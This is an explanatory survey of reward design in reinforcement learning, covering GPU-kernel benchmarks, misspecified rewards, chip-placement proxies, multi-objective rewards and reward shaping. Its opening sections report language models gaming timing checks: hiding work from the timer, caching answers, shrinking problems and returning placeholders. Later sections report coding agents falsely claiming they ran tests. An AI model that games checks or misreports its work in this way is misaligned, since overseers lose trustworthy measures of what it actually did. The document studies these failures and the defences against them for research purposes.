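In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to speed up kernels, which are programs for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI systems. They used the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark. They described execution speed as a "uniquely clear reward signal" and calculated the reward by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the model's version, so a program that took half as long as the reference received a reward of 2.

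A GPU can process several queues of work at once, called streams. KernelBench started and stopped its timer on the main stream. During training, the model began to write programs that moved work onto extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. If a program needs 10 milliseconds but the main stream is free after 0.5, the measured speedup is twentyfold over a reference that also takes 10. Of the 250 programs, 82 used this trick, and the reported overall speedup was 18-fold.

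The model found other exploits. Some programs reduced the size of the problem they were supposed to solve. Others stored an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same memory address. The old answer occasionally passed the correctness check because the check allowed small differences. GitHub users also discovered programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped.

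Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the stream exploit. They changed the timer to wait for every stream and required each program to return a finished result before the timer stopped. When a reward jumped sharply, a second model inspected the code and compared it with the three most similar known exploits. They also capped how much any one high reward could influence training. The final system achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times, but half the programs achieved 1.42 times or less.

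Even without exploits, speed was hard to measure because the same program's running time varied noticeably between runs. The researchers reserved a GPU for each test, ran the two programs in random order for 30 minutes and took the median of seven group averages. If a test showed more than a threefold speedup, they repeated it on another GPU.

Similar behaviour has appeared in other projects. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU programs, reports agents that hid work from the timer, reused stored results or tampered with the test environment. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits, including programs that ran a new kernel and ignored its output. Some newer benchmarks are designed from the start to guard against this. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts its timer in a separate process that the generated code cannot reach, and *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects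 any run whose timing can no longer be trusted.

These defences address measurement errors, which were not the fault in CoastRunners. The boat did hit the targets, so a better points counter would not have changed its behaviour. The GPU programs ran slower than the timer recorded, and a better timer removed the false gain.

### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

The 2022 experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested what happens to flawed rewards as agents become more capable. The researchers used four simulated tasks:

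- **Traffic:** the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among human-like drivers, and should keep journeys short and driving smooth.
- **COVID-19 policy:** it raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose:** every five minutes, it chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
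- **Riverraid:** it flies a plane in an Atari game.

For each task, the researchers defined a true reward and wrote flawed versions of it, nine in all. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, others used a different set of quantities, and one measured the right kind of thing over too small an area. The main test varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

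| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Quantities | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Area | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Health cost penalised too little | Weights | No |
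| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Quantities | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Quantities | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces financial cost | Quantities | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some model size. It fell in only one of the four cases with errors in weighting, compared with three of the four where the reward used different quantities. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The table also covers only the effect of model size. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight did eventually lower the true reward.

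The clearest sudden change in behaviour came from replacing journey time with average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto the highway and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the other cars drive faster. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel, and one of them has to merge. If it merges and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20 and the average journey takes 50 seconds. If it waits, the other nine can drive at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 22.5. But if it is still waiting after five minutes, the average journey takes at least 66 seconds. Waiting longer increases the average journey time but doesn't lower the average speed any further, because the stopped car's speed is already zero.

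Checking whether such a proxy correlates with the true reward can fail to reveal the problem. The researchers measured this correlation over 30 runs of each agent they examined and found that it was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward later fell. The check is based on behaviour an agent already shows, so it can miss a new strategy that a larger model might find. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

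The size of the harm depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The researchers scored treatment by cost, at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, so the larger models scored worse. A patient who cared more about safety than money might still prefer the larger models' treatment. The flawed reward helped in Riverraid, where larger models trained to survive while shooting as little as possible flew better and earned more points.

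Later work with coding agents also finds that capable models exploit flawed rewards, but it suggests that exploitation does not simply increase with capability. *Kevin* (2025), another project on GPU programs, reported frequent exploits in a small model that could seldom write a correct kernel. Copying the reference program was often the only way the model earned any reward, so training reinforced copying. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which still exploited the reward by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones, where the real gains were, untouched. *SpecBench* also found that weaker models did worse on hidden tests. A weak agent may exploit a reward because it cannot do the task, while a strong one may do so because it can find strategies the designer missed. *Kevin* does not test for the sudden drops seen in 2022, since that would require a series of models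 trained on the same reward.

### A disputed proxy in chip design

In chip design, engineers disagree about whether the usual proxy for the quality of a placement is good enough. Placement decides the positions of large blocks such as memories, called macros, and up to millions of small standard cells. Engineers ultimately want low power use, high speed and a small area, but they can measure these reliably only after several more steps, including routing the wires, and an agent needs feedback much sooner.

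Researchers usually estimate wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected pins and adding its width and height:

$$\text{estimated wire length} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left[(\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)\right]$$

Pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) contribute 3 + 4 = 7. The calculation is fast, but it doesn't account for whether there is room for the wires. If too many have to pass through the same region, some must take detours. Designers therefore add an estimate of congestion and a measure of density, which shows how much component area covers each part of the chip. *MaskPlace* (2022), which introduces a learning method for placement, notes that components can overlap even when density is low.

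Google's AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system for chip placement, learns from a reward based on wire length, congestion and density. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), its developers' defense of the system, reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. It also reports that in a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

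The developers were responding in part to a 2023 paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AlphaChip's reward did not correlate well with final chip quality. Goldie and colleagues call that correlation study flawed. They also object that Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaChip without its usual training on other chips, with far less computing power, and on older chip technologies. They acknowledge that older technologies might need different congestion or density terms, because crowded wiring becomes a problem at lower densities on modern chips. By that account, a reward that suits one manufacturing process may need changes for another.

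Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) also present evidence against the usual proxies in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. They ran six placement methods on 20 circuits, then completed the remaining design steps to measure the final result. The early proxies correlated only weakly with final quality, and a method could score best on one of them and still produce an unsatisfactory chip. AlphaChip was not among the methods they describe, so the study is more relevant to the proxies than to Google's system.

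*See it to Place it* (2026), which proposes another placement method, defends the standard objective, wire length. It argues that wire length targets physical causes of final performance, while a score taken at the end of the design process also reflects choices made after placement. It concedes that a layout with shorter wires can be harder to route, so it checks congestion separately.

Both sides may be partly right. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts worth building. It is weaker evidence that the reward measures layout quality well, because the chip team did not have to accept whatever scored best. Goldie and colleagues recall that they worked for a long time to earn the team's trust, even after their layouts beat human experts' layouts on the metrics. A proxy can be good enough to generate candidates for engineers to check but too inaccurate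 to show which of two methods makes better chips.

Designers can also measure something closer to the final result. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) compares wire length for the macros alone with wire length after the standard cells are also placed. The second measure is closer to final performance but takes much longer to compute. *PPAPlace* (2026) trains a model to predict final quality from an early layout, and examines which design stage provides training data that best preserves the final ranking. The ranking matters because an optimiser will choose the worse of two layouts if the predictions reverse their order, while an error that is the same for every layout doesn't affect its choice.

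### Choosing and protecting the measures

Where possible, a designer should reward the outcome rather than a method of reaching it. The racing agent was rewarded for hitting targets, which was supposed to be part of racing, but it could hit them without racing. Rewarding the outcome also lets an agent find a better method than the one the designer had in mind.

The designer should then use the strongest automatic check the task allows. For software, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends running the code and its tests wherever possible. A program can closely resemble a correct one and still fail, so the survey recommends using similarity to a known solution mainly where the code cannot run, as with an unfinished fragment. Human or model judgements can help assess qualities such as readability, preferably only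 after a program has passed its tests.

Even a strong check of the outcome can miss bad behaviour along the way. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The tests used for the reward examined only the final state of the computer, so an agent could falsely report that it had run its own tests and still earn full reward. The researchers identified eight common kinds of mistake and started training runs from points just before the agent had made one of them. A run earned reward only if it passed the tests and a second model judged that the agent had avoided the mistake. The mistakes they measured became 43% to 57% less frequent on average. This reward covers part of the agent's method as well as the outcome, but it depends on the second model's judgement.

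The designer should also keep at least one measure out of training. *SpecBench* counts a change as reward hacking if it improves the public score without improving a private one. It also tested giving the agent feedback from a critic that flagged likely hacking. This helped in some settings on GPU tasks but not consistently on another set of problems, so the private score was still needed. For the quadrotor, real flights were the measure kept out of training. Mysore and colleagues found that agents trained for longer improved in simulation but often flew worse on the real aircraft, so they stopped training early.

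A measure stays independent only if the designer does not use it to choose between agents. Tian and colleagues selected their final agent partly by its score on one benchmark, where it beat a leading agent of the same size by 4.4 percentage points. On a second benchmark, which they had not used to select the agent, the lead was 0.7 points. The second benchmark is also harder, which may explain some of the difference, but its result is the safer estimate of how much the agent improved.

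## Combining several aims in one number

A designer who has decided what to measure usually ends up with several measures, but a standard learning agent needs a single number at each step. Most designers combine the measures in a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ is one attribute, such as progress, energy use or collisions, and its weight $w_i$ sets how much it counts. The room heater had a reward of this kind. A weighted sum is easy to compute, gives the agent some credit for improving any attribute, and works with every standard algorithm.

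### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum works only if the designer can convert every attribute into a common unit. The heater's weights make ten minutes of electricity worth two square degrees of discomfort. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Energy has a market price, and the designer could estimate what passengers would pay to arrive sooner, but a price for safety is much harder to defend.

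A weighted sum also assumes a constant rate of exchange. Suppose the taxi loses 1 point per minute of travel and 2 points per kilowatt-hour. It will accept up to two minutes of delay to save a kilowatt-hour, whether the passenger has an hour to spare or is about to miss a flight. A curved term, like the squares in LQR, can increase the penalty for each further minute of delay. But that penalty can't depend on the other attributes, because the sum adds each term separately.

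A weighted sum cannot make any requirement absolute. A large enough gain in one term can make up for any loss in another, so if the penalty for a collision is finite, enough progress justifies some risk of a collision.

### A factory heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory at TU Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a storage tank holds heat for later. The water should be at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when only the building needs heat. Every three minutes, the agent picked one of three settings for each of the four devices, which gives 81 possible actions.

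The researchers judged controllers by five metrics: operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and CO₂ emissions. Of these, only operating cost is measured in money. The reward combined the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with weighted penalties for temperature errors, for switching units on, for running them too briefly and for ending a training run early. It had no separate terms for efficiency or emissions, although burning less gas improves both and lowers operating cost.

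Because the cost terms were already measured in money, the researchers had to set weights only for the other terms. They used the plant's existing rule-based controller as a reference to keep those weights realistic. An existing controller is a sensible reference because operators already accept how often it switches units and how far it lets the temperature drop. But the new weights may carry over a poor compromise from the old rules.

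The researchers handled one requirement outside the weighted sum. The heat and power units must run for at least three hours on average, so the software blocked any action that would stop a unit sooner, however much gas it would save. The old controller also took over as a safeguard whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range.

The table compares the old rules with the agent over 90 simulated days and three days on the real plant. Security of supply is measured by the shortfall below the target temperature, and wear by the average running time of the heat and power units, where longer is better.

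| Metric | Term in the reward | Simulation: rules | Simulation: agent | Real plant: rules | Real plant: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | Priced | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | Weighted penalty | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | None | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time (hours) | Weighted penalties | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
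| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | None | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the agent cut costs by 18% and did better on every metric except wear. Its units ran for less than a third as long between stops, though still longer than the three-hour minimum. Under the chosen weights, this was a good trade, but whether it is one in practice depends on how much sooner the units would wear out, and the designers had no market price for that.

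On the real plant, the agent did worse than the old rules on four of the five metrics, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Its total reward was also lower, broadly in line with the metrics, which points to the simulation as the main cause of the reversal. The researchers had calibrated the simulation to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days, but several fitted values were at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests errors in the model.

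In both settings, the agent also left one heat and power unit off the whole time and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, instead of storing heat to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons: the agent had no forecasts, the weights may not have rewarded long-term savings enough, and the discount factor gave later savings too little weight. A day has 480 three-minute steps, so a saving made a day later counts for less than 1% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 62% at 0.999. Three days on one plant are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

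### A language model whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

On the Darmstadt plant, the reward and most of the metrics got worse together. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which they moved in opposite directions. Verma was training a language model to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

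- **Correctness:** how closely the words of the answer matched the right answer, from 0 to 1.
- **Grounding:** how far the answer drew on the passages the model had retrieved.
- **Cost:** a penalty for each search.
- **Redundancy:** a penalty for repeating similar searches.
- **Valid actions:** a penalty for malformed search commands.

After 500 training steps, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000 the reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The model was making about one search per question and scoring about 88% on grounding, so it looked economical and careful. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong answers that the system cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

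Verma argues that new weights would not have solved the problem, because the model could earn the other terms without answering correctly. An invented example with two of those terms shows how this happens. Suppose the model could learn any of four strategies:

| Strategy | Share of answers correct | Grounding | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research carefully | 0.50 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Quote the first passage found | 0.35 | 0.9 | 1 |
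| Answer from memory | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep searching for something to quote | 0.40 | 1.0 | 6 |

The designer wants careful research. The next table gives each strategy's average reward under three pairs of weights, first as a plain sum and then with a gate that counts the other terms only when the answer is correct. The highest reward in each column is in bold.

| Strategy | Sum: grounding 0.5, search 0.01 | Sum: 0.5, 0.05 | Sum: 0.1, 0.15 | Gate: 0.5, 0.01 | Gate: 0.5, 0.05 | Gate: 0.1, 0.15 |
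|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research carefully | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.11 | **0.60** | **0.55** | **0.36** |
| Quote the first passage | 0.79 | **0.75** | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Answer from memory | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Keep searching | **0.84** | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

With the first weights, endless searching gets the highest plain sum. If the designer raises the search penalty, the model scores highest by quoting the first passage it finds. If the designer then cuts the grounding weight and raises the penalty again, it scores highest by answering from memory. With weights of 0.1 for grounding and 0.05 per search, careful research does score highest, with 0.41 against 0.39. But a designer who doesn't know the strategies in advance would have trouble finding those weights, and a new strategy could easily overturn such a small lead.

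Verma's gate multiplies the other terms by a number that depends on the correctness score $F$:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F) \times (\text{the other four terms}), \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a correct one. It rises smoothly, so a nearly correct answer still gets some reward for good grounding. In the example, careful research now scores highest with all three pairs of weights.

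A gate still lets the model trade some accuracy for the other terms. With a grounding weight of 3 and a search penalty of 0.05, endless searching would score 1.19 and careful research 1.10. A gated penalty can also push a correct answer's score below a wrong one's. At 0.15 per search, a correct but ungrounded answer after ten searches scores −0.10, while a wrong answer scores 0. And if the model is almost never right, the gate rarely opens and the model learns almost nothing from the other terms. For such tasks, Verma recommends first training the model on examples or giving partial credit.

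Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but how much it helped is uncertain. In a separate test, a model trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the weighted sum may not have been the only cause of the earlier collapse. The best gated model also used another technique to keep it exploring. Two evaluations of that model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

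Verma also tried rescaling the terms so that each varied by the same amount. This can prevent a term that varies widely from dominating the sum despite a small weight, but it also gave correctness no more influence than avoiding repeated searches, and the model did worse.

### Limits, priorities and logical rules

A designer may find it easier to state a limit than a rate of exchange. For the heating network, the aim could be to minimise cost while keeping the average temperature shortfall below 1 K. Researchers call this a constrained problem. If $J_0$ is the expected return from the main reward $r_0$, and $J_1$ is the expected amount of some cost $c_1$, the problem is:

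$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_1(\pi) \le d$$

A common method trains the agent on $r_0 - \lambda c_1$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_1 - d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent's average shortfall is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a limit of 1 K, a shortfall of 3.5 K raises $\lambda$ by 0.25. In effect, the method searches for the weight that meets the limit. Training is less stable because the reward keeps changing, and the agent may alternate between breaking the limit and meeting it. The limit also applies only to the average, so a controller with no shortfall for nine days and a 10 K shortfall on the tenth still meets a 1 K limit.

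A strict priority order goes further by comparing policies on the most important aim and using the next one only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words. For two aims, $u$ beats $v$ if

$$u_1 > v_1, \quad \text{or} \quad u_1 = v_1 \text{ and } u_2 > v_2$$

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a case in which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but picks the more rewarding of two equally safe routes.

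This order matches what people often mean by "safety first", but it can be too strict. A taxi that ranks safety first might never leave the depot, since every trip carries some risk. Exact ties are also rare when the agent has to estimate safety from noisy data, so the second aim may rarely affect its choices. Some algorithms therefore allow a small loss on the first aim before considering the next.

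A large enough weight on safety can sometimes ensure that the safer policy ranks first. If the rewards for the other aim differ by at most 100 between any two policies, and their safety probabilities are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, any weight above 100,000 is enough. If the probabilities can be arbitrarily close, no finite weight is enough.

Another approach is to learn a separate estimate of the future return for each aim and combine the estimates afterwards. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use this for robot control. They score each aim from 0 to 1 at every step, so that its discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and multiply by $1-\gamma$ to bring the estimate back to the same scale. The results $f_1, \dots, f_n$ then go into a power mean:

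$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls toward $-\infty$, the worst-scoring aim counts for more, and the mean approaches the lowest score. If two aims, each scored from 0 to 1, have a power mean of 0.6, one of them can score as low as 0.2 when $p = 1$, but no lower than about 0.47 when $p = -2$.

Their toy example shows why an average can be a bad way to combine competing aims. Two aims receive efforts $b_1$ and $b_2$ between 0 and 1, and effort on one reduces success at the other:

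$$f_1 = b_1(1 - \alpha b_2), \qquad f_2 = b_2(1 - \alpha b_1)$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, full effort on one aim and none on the other gives scores of 1 and 0. An effort of 0.625 on each gives 0.31 and 0.31. The lopsided result has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.31, and with any other pair of weights, full effort on one of the two aims still scores highest. The geometric mean (the power mean at $p = 0$) is higher for the balanced result, 0.31 to 0, because a zero on either aim makes it zero.

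The same researchers built a small logical language on top of these means. A designer can write that the agent should meet both aims, or either one, and can give one aim lower priority by adding an offset $\delta$ to its score:

$$f \;\rightarrow\; \frac{f + \delta}{1 + \delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an energy-saving score of 0.2 counts as 0.47, so training concentrates on the other aim until that aim catches up. The software turns the statement into a formula that the agent can learn from. The researchers report that their method needed as little as a fifth of the practice that soft actor-critic did. The designer still has to decide what counts as 0, 0.5 or 1 for each aim, and poor choices distort the priorities. The agent also has to learn several estimates instead of one.

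Other logical languages describe the order of events. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) presents software that lets users state goals in a language close to ordinary English. The software translates the goals into temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "eventually reach 70 °C and always stay below 85 °C". It then builds an automaton, a small program that tracks the agent's progress toward the goal, and uses it to give rewards along the way. The designer doesn't have to write the reward by hand, but the agent still follows a rule exactly as written, even if the designer forgot something.

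### Whether one number can express every aim

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If this is true, a suitable reward function exists for every goal, even when a designer can't find it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that the hypothesis fails for some simple tasks if the reward may depend only on the current situation and action. In their example, there are two situations and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each situation. Similarly, a factory might spread wear between two pumps by running one during the day and the other at night, in either order.

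Suppose pump A earns $a_1$ by day and $a_2$ at night, and pump B earns $b_1$ and $b_2$. The two good schedules earn $a_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 + a_2$. The two bad ones, which use the same pump twice, earn $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$. But

$$(a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2) = (a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$$

The two good schedules together earn exactly as much as the two bad ones, so the good schedules cannot both earn more than each of the bad ones. Discounting the night's rewards does not help, because it changes both totals equally. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

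The problem disappears if the controller's description of the situation includes which pump ran during the day. The reward can then be 1 at night for using the other pump. The automaton in Zhao and Campos's method provides this memory. Using more than one number also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can single out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the pumps, one component could count shifts on A and another shifts on B, and the designer could require at least one of each.

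Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and prove that a single reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal | Aims the designer considers impossible to compare |
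| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | A limit on an average |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety |
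| Temporal indifference | Putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1 | The pump schedule without memory |

The first four are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility in economics. The fifth makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone. The factor it mentions is the discount factor, which may vary between steps. In the pump schedule, running pump A by day makes B the better choice at night, and running B by day makes A the better choice. This breaks the fifth condition because multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it.

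The heating network shows how a limit on an average violates independence. Suppose the average shortfall must not exceed 1 K. Controller A costs 10 and has a shortfall of 1 K, while B costs 6 and has a shortfall of 2 K, so only A is allowed. Suppose the plant then uses a third controller, with a cost of 12 and no shortfall, on half of all days. Using A on the other days gives an average cost of 11 and an average shortfall of 0.5 K. Using B instead gives a cost of 9 and a shortfall of 1 K, which is allowed and cheaper. No single reward can produce this switch in preference from A to B.

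Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a closely related result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a designer ranks policies by their expected returns on several separate rewards, a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, limits on average returns, or the goal of maximising the worst-scoring aim. Verma's gate is consistent with this result because it combines the terms within each answer before any averaging, which produces an ordinary single reward.

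These limits matter less if the designer only needs the reward to rank the best policy first. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some reward. They still focus on the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on randomly generated tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which could matter to an engineer who trains in simulation. The method needs an exact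 model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. The Darmstadt engineers had an imperfect simulation and no such list, so they could not have used the method to find a perfect reward for their plant, even if one existed.

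## Adding hints that make learning faster

Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly can be hard to learn from. A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only at success or failure, and dense if the agent receives it at nearly every step.

A sparse reward often matches the designer's goal more closely than a dense one, because it usually rewards the outcome itself and includes no guess about how to reach it. But the agent learns almost nothing until it first succeeds by chance. Suppose a robot has to make ten correct choices in a row, each from four actions. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in $4^{10}$, or about a million, attempts. At one minute per attempt, that is about two years of practice. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that attempts are easy to collect in games and simulators,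 which helps to explain reinforcement learning's success there.

A reward at every step can still give an agent no guidance. In an example from *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024), an agent on a grid receives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every move earns the same −1, so it has no way to tell good moves from bad ones.

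In reward shaping, designers add reward for behaviour they think will help, such as getting closer to the goal. This can make learning much faster, but the agent optimises the added reward along with the original one.

### An agent that goes in circles

Suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal. It gets a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 for arriving. Walking straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15. Stepping forward and back for 1,000 steps earns 500 without ever reaching the goal.

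Discounting can hide the fault. With a discount factor of 0.99, the straight walk scores 14.5 and endless stepping back and forth scores 50.3. Below a factor of about 0.96, the straight walk scores higher, so the fault may appear unexpectedly if a designer later raises the factor.

Penalizing each step does not necessarily stop an agent from going back and forth to collect the reward added as a hint. In an example from Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gives a net reward of 1, so an agent that makes enough of them collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

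In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away, so it learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

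Course slides from Brown University (2024) point out that a bonus for balancing could also make the bicycle circle if turning towards the goal risks a fall. They describe a similar problem with a soccer robot that gets extra reward for reaching the ball. If a goal is worth 10 and each touch 0.1, the robot earns more by touching the ball over 100 times than by scoring once. Knox and colleagues found that unsafe shaping is also common in published rewards for self-driving cars.

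### Potential-based shaping

In all these cases, the agent can collect the same bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that prevents this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

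$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each one as usual:

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

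Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After $T$ steps, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The second term depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Klassen notes that a policy close to the best under the shaped reward is also equally close under the original one.

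For the circling agent, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. Without discounting, a step forward now earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so a round trip earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted totals are:

| Behaviour | Reward for arriving | Simple progress bonus | Potential-based bonus | Total with simple bonus | Total with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
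| Walk straight to the goal | 9.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |

A single round trip from the starting point still earns a little, because the step forward adds 1.04 and the step back subtracts 0.95. But an endless series of round trips adds up to only 5, the same as the hints for walking straight to the goal, and only an agent that reaches the goal also gets the 9.6.

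Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of bonus for single steps is safe in every possible environment. Some other bonuses are safe in particular environments, but the designer has to know enough about the environment to prove that they are safe.

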